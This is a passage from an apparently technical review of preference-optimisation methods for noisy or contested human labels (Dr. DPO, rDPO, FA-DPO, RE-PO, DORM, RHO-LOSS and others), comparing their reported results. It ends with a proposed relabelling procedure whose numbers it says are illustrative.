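Dr. DPO was more accurate than DPO at every flip rate tested, but its accuracy fell by 7.4 points when 40% of labels were flipped, nearly as much as DPO's 8.4. Most of its lead was already present with no labels flipped, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors already in the dataset. When GPT-4 compared Dr. DPO's responses with the dataset's preferred responses, Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% with no flips to 61.7% with 40% flipped. Extra errors should not improve a model, so these win rates probably vary by several points for other reasons.

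#### The 60/40 dispute

If a share q of the labels favours A, the best prediction for A is q(1 − ε) + (1 − q)ε under cDPO and (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) under rDPO, as long as the rDPO value is between 0 and 1. The table compares a 60/40 dispute without errors with a unanimous preference in which 20% of labels were flipped.

| Method | Unanimous, 20% flipped | 60/40 dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answer | 1.00 | 0.60 |
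| DPO | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.4 | no finite optimum | 1.00 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With β′ = 1, the average probability of the labels in the dispute is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. Dr. DPO therefore trains the model toward the majority label and disregards the minority, as the noise-tolerant part of ROPO's loss does.

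rDPO can preserve a dispute, but only if ε counts mistakes and nothing else. If annotators split 60/40 and then flip 20% of their labels by accident, 56% of labels favour A, and rDPO with ε = 0.2 restores the prediction to 0.6. A developer who reads the often-quoted 20–40% noise figure as an error rate might set ε to 0.4, which would erase the minority completely. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning ε by cross-validation, but this scores the model against labels that contain both mistakes and disagreement.

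### With a flip probability for each pair

Xu and colleagues, whose flip probabilities came up earlier, estimate ε separately for each pair. Their method, FA-DPO, trains on the probability of seeing the label after a possible flip:

FA-DPO loss = −log [ (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) ]

The gradient factor now depends on both the margin and ε:

| Model margin m | ε = 0 (DPO) | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
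| −4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.01 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| +2 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0 | −0.23 |
| +4 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.05 |

At a noise rate of ε = 0.5, the label carries no information and has no effect on training. Above 0.5, the sign reverses and the model learns to prefer the response the annotator rejected. This could correct a misconception that annotators share, which a single noise rate below 0.5 cannot do. A 2026 method called wDPO also avoids a uniform correction by treating strong contradictions and ambiguous pairs differently.

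ε is hard to estimate. If 60% of labels favour A, this could be a 60/40 dispute with no flips, a 70/30 dispute with 25% flips, or a unanimous preference with 40% flips. All three make the labels equally likely, so the estimate depends on the flip model's assumptions. FA-DPO's flip model is a logistic regression on features such as length. If annotators both disagree more and make more mistakes on long responses, the regression cannot separate the two effects. Xu and colleagues prove that their estimate converges quickly, but only if the model already predicts people's true preferences.

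Their test suited the method. They created the errors with a logistic model of the same general kind, flipping every label whose computed flip probability exceeded 0.8. Before adding these flips, they removed UltraFeedback pairs with rating gaps of 0.5 or less. The table gives Pythia-1B's accuracy on unaltered test labels.

| Flipped labels | DPO | rDPO | ROPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.2% | 70.1% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
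| 20% | 58.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 69.8% |
| 40% | 51.9% | 47.7% | 54.1% | 70.8% |

FA-DPO's performance hardly dropped, because the flips followed a rule that it could learn and reverse. Real annotators are unlikely to follow such an exact rule. rDPO did worse than plain DPO at a 40% flip rate, because it assumes that flips are spread evenly over the data. Without added flips, FA-DPO was more accurate than DPO, but its win rate was almost the same (66.9% against 67.0%).

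### With annotator identities

A careless annotator leaves a trail of bad labels. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use this to estimate a reliability η for each annotator, defined as the probability that one of their labels is correct. Training alternates between two steps:

- For each label, compute the probability w that it is correct, given the model's current prediction p and the annotator's reliability: w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)].
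- Update the model with weight w on the label and 1 − w on its opposite, and move each annotator's η towards the average w of their labels.

A label at a margin of −2 has a 93% chance of being correct if the annotator's reliability is 0.99, 55% if it is 0.9, and 24% if it is 0.7. The same high loss therefore suggests a difficult pair when reliability is 0.99 and a wrong label when it is 0.7.

In the DPO version, the gradient factor is w − p, which equals FA-DPO's factor with ε = 1 − η. When η is above one half, w is always larger than p, so a suspicious label from a generally reliable annotator has less influence but still moves training towards the response the annotator chose. This differs from Cao and colleagues' account, in which a low w turns training towards the opposite response.

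Some of the labels that RE-PO rates as unlikely to be correct are clearly bad. In one UltraFeedback prompt, the task is to classify a text about a film by giving a number from 1 to 14 and nothing else. The preferred response gives the right number, then invents further problems and answers some of them wrongly. The rejected response gives the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated about a 4% chance that this label was correct.

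The benchmark gains are harder to credit to annotator identities because the main experiments used datasets without them and treated all labels as one annotator's work. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, including results from MultiPref, where RE-PO could track 227 annotators.

| Model | Training data | Annotators modelled | DPO | RE-PO version of DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
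| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback prompts | 1 | 28.5% | 35.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback prompts | 1 | 40.8% | 44.1% |
| Mistral-7B | MultiPref | 227 | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | MultiPref | 227 | 36.7% | 41.1% |

Cao and colleagues did not run RE-PO on MultiPref with all the annotators pooled, so their results don't show how much knowing the annotators' identities adds. The gain for Mistral also depends on the starting reliability. It was 7 points at 0.9, but between 2 and 3 points at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

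RE-PO assumes that each pair has a single noise-free preference, so it can mistake a consistent minority for unreliable annotators. Suppose that 60% of annotators always prefer direct answers and 40% always prefer cautious ones. RE-PO can fit these labels perfectly by treating direct answers as always better and giving the first group a reliability of 1 and the second a reliability of 0. It would then count each of the second group's labels as evidence for the response they rejected. In a real dataset, most pairs do not involve this difference, so the second group's estimated reliability would fall only a little. Checking whether annotators make the same choice when they see a pair again would be a fairer measure of reliability.

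### With model uncertainty or trusted data

A model can be unsure about a pair, or it can confidently reject the label. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DORM*, treat the first as a sign of a useful example and the second as a sign of an error. Their reward model predicts ratings. They run it several times on each response with random parts of the network switched off, and give the response a starting weight of

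exp(u − γq)

where u is the variance of the predictions, q is the distance between the label and the average prediction, divided by the range of the predictions, and γ sets how much q matters.

To test this, they took 1,000 hard examples, in which people had rated the two responses within a point of each other, and 1,000 noisy ones, made by adding random errors to the ratings. The hard examples had an average u of 0.23 and q of 0.34, while the noisy ones had averages of 0.14 and 0.62. With γ = 1, these averages would give a weight of 0.90 for the hard examples and 0.62 for the noisy ones. The difference in q is partly due to how the noisy examples were made, because adding an error to a rating usually moves it away from the prediction. Annotators' real mistakes also tend to fall on close pairs, where both u and q may be high.

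DORM then adjusts the weights to lower the reward model's loss on a separate validation set with trusted labels, while keeping the weights close to their starting values. On RewardBench, ordinary training scored 85.3%, the starting weights alone 86.4%, the validation step alone 89.1%, and both together 90.2%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the trusted labels. The comparison is reasonably fair because ordinary training also had the validation data, as extra training examples.

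In practice, however, Zhang and colleagues saved computation by setting one weight for each of their five source datasets. During training, the weight of the human-rated HelpSteer2 rose from 0.26 to 0.32, while the weight of OffsetBias fell from 0.16 to 0.06. Weighting by dataset can identify a source that doesn't help, but it cannot separate wrong labels from difficult pairs within a source.

When annotators split 60/40 on a pair, a method like DORM with a weight for each label would set those weights according to the validation set. If the trusted labels in that set also split 60/40, neither side loses weight. If the developer cleaned the validation set by keeping only majority labels, minority labels in the training data raise the validation loss and lose weight, because the trusted set represents only the majority.

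#### Subtracting the loss that remains

Mindermann and colleagues, who showed that selecting high-loss images mostly selects mislabelled ones, proposed a different use of extra data. They first train a reference model on separate examples. The reducible held-out loss of a training example, or RHO-LOSS, is

current model's loss − reference model's loss

and training concentrates on the examples where this is highest. The table applies the idea to preference labels, with a margin of −2 for each model that contradicts the label and +2 for a model that has learned it. In the last two rows, the current model is undecided and the reference model has learned the 60/40 split.

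| Label | Current loss | Reference loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Correct, learned by the reference model | 2.13 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Correct, too hard for both models | 2.13 | 2.13 | 0 |
| Majority side of a 60/40 dispute | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Minority side of a 60/40 dispute | 0.69 | 0.92 | −0.22 |

Unlike the loss, this measure ranks the learnable pair far above the wrong label. It also handles the dispute fairly well. It favours majority labels at first, but once the model's probability for A passes 0.6, their reducible loss becomes negative and that of the minority labels becomes positive. Selection then pulls the model back towards the reference model's prediction.

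The result depends on the quality of the reference model. If the model prefers the misleading explanation about February 1900, it gives the correct label a high loss, so the pair looks useless. A reference model trained on majority votes would also make a 60/40 split between annotators look almost unanimous.

### With new labels

In *VA-Judger*, Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) wanted Gemini 3.1 Pro to supply the preferences for training a reward model for generated video with sound. Gemini agreed with human annotators on 80% of 200 pairs from the easy stage of training, which compares different generators with a clear gap in quality. It agreed on only 60% of 200 hard pairs, each made by running one generator twice on the same prompt. The 95% interval around that 60% runs from 53% to 67%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

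So Huang and colleagues had people label all 9,146 hard pairs. Annotators chose the better clip and marked the qualities that decided their choice, such as sound quality or how well the sound matched the picture. Gemini still wrote the explanations for fine-tuning, but the researchers kept an explanation only if it chose the same clip as the annotator and scored that clip higher on every quality the annotator had marked. This left 4,436 explanations. A final stage of reinforcement learning used the human labels for nearly all the hard pairs, including pairs whose explanations had been discarded.

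The finished reward model matched people's preferences on 66% of 250 new hard pairs, compared with about 55% for the model it started from, so the human labels clearly helped. But Huang and colleagues do not report how often annotators agreed with each other, so some of the judge's 40% disagreement may reflect differences of taste rather than error.

### A procedure for sorting high-loss pairs

Collecting several new labels per pair would help to tell wrong, contested and difficult pairs apart. The procedure proposed below is based on the evidence so far, but nobody has tested it as a whole. Its numbers are invented for illustration.

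Suppose a developer has 50,000 preference pairs. The developer can compute each pair's held-out loss, so that memorisation does not hide errors, and then draw a random sample of 200 from the 10,000 pairs with the highest loss.

Each pair should get fresh labels from five annotators who have not seen it or its old label, for a total of 1,000 labels. The responses should appear in random order, and annotators should be able to search the web, mark both responses as acceptable, and give a short reason for their choice.

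Votes are a starting point for sorting the pairs, but relying on them alone misclassifies many pairs. If annotators err 10% of the time on pairs with a right answer, five votes will split 3–2 on 8% of those pairs. If opinion on a contested pair is 60/40, there is a 42% chance that the five votes will split 4–1 or 5–0. In a sample with 80 contested pairs and 120 others, votes alone would make about 34 contested pairs look settled and about 10 of the others look contested. A reviewer therefore needs to read the annotators' reasons too.

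| What the reviewer finds | Kind of pair |
|---|---|
| At least four fresh labels match the old one, and the reasons point to a fault in the other response that a reviewer can verify | Difficult but correct |
| At most one fresh label matches, and the old label rests on a slip or a missed fault | Wrong label |
| Annotators give defensible reasons that rest on taste, values or different readings of the prompt | Contested |
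| Annotators disagree about a fact | Look it up, then class the label as wrong or as difficult but correct |

The reviewer should check factual claims even when all five annotators agree, since they may share a misconception. Where possible, the reviewer should also show the original annotator the new reasons and ask whether the old label was a mistake.

When a share s is estimated from a random sample of 200 pairs, its standard error is √(s(1 − s)/200). For a share of 30%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 6 percentage points in each direction.

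| Kind | Pairs in the sample | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 60 | 30% | 24–36% |
| Contested | 80 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Difficult but correct | 60 | 30% | 24–36% |

The 10,000 high-loss pairs would then contain roughly 2,400 to 3,600 wrong labels. These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in classifying the sampled pairs. Halving their width would take 800 pairs and 4,000 labels. The intervals are also wider for subsets. If only 40 of the sampled pairs were about safety, a 40% share among them would have an interval of about 25–55%, so a developer who cares about refusals should draw a separate sample of safety prompts.

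**Choose a treatment for each kind.**

- **Wrong labels:** correct the ones the reviewer has found. Flipping every high-loss label would be a mistake here, because it would spoil as many difficult but correct labels as it repaired wrong ones.
- **Contested pairs about taste or interpretation:** train on the split instead of a single winner. For a 3–2 vote the loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is the cDPO loss with ε set to 0.4 by the votes on that pair. Five votes give only a rough estimate of opinion, so it helps to pool similar pairs or use a reward model that predicts the spread.
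- **Value-laden pairs:** decide openly what the model should do, or train it to respond differently to different groups. Until then, leave these pairs at their ordinary weight, because the loss function should not settle the question by accident.
- **Difficult but correct pairs:** raise their weight modestly, perhaps up to double, as in the mathematics experiments. If held-out loss on similar pairs does not fall, the model may be too small to learn from them.

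**Extend the treatment to the other 9,800 pairs.** Five labels for each would cost 49,000 labels. A cheaper way to find pairs worth upweighting is to ask for one fresh label on each, then a second only where the first confirmed the old label. Suppose a fresh annotator confirms 90% of correct labels, 10% of wrong ones and 40% of contested ones, since high-loss labels on contested pairs mostly come from the minority. Starting from the shares above, the mix changes as follows:

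| Fresh labels that all match the old one | Pairs left, out of 9,800 | Wrong | Contested | Difficult but correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None collected | 9,800 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| One | about 4,500 | 7% | 35% | 59% |
| Two | about 3,000 | 1% | 21% | 78% |

This takes about 14,300 labels and removes nearly all the wrong pairs, along with about a fifth of the difficult but correct ones. Contested pairs are harder to remove, so about one in five of the remaining pairs would still be contested. The developer should upweight only the pairs that pass both checks and keep the unconfirmed contested pairs in the training data at ordinary weight.
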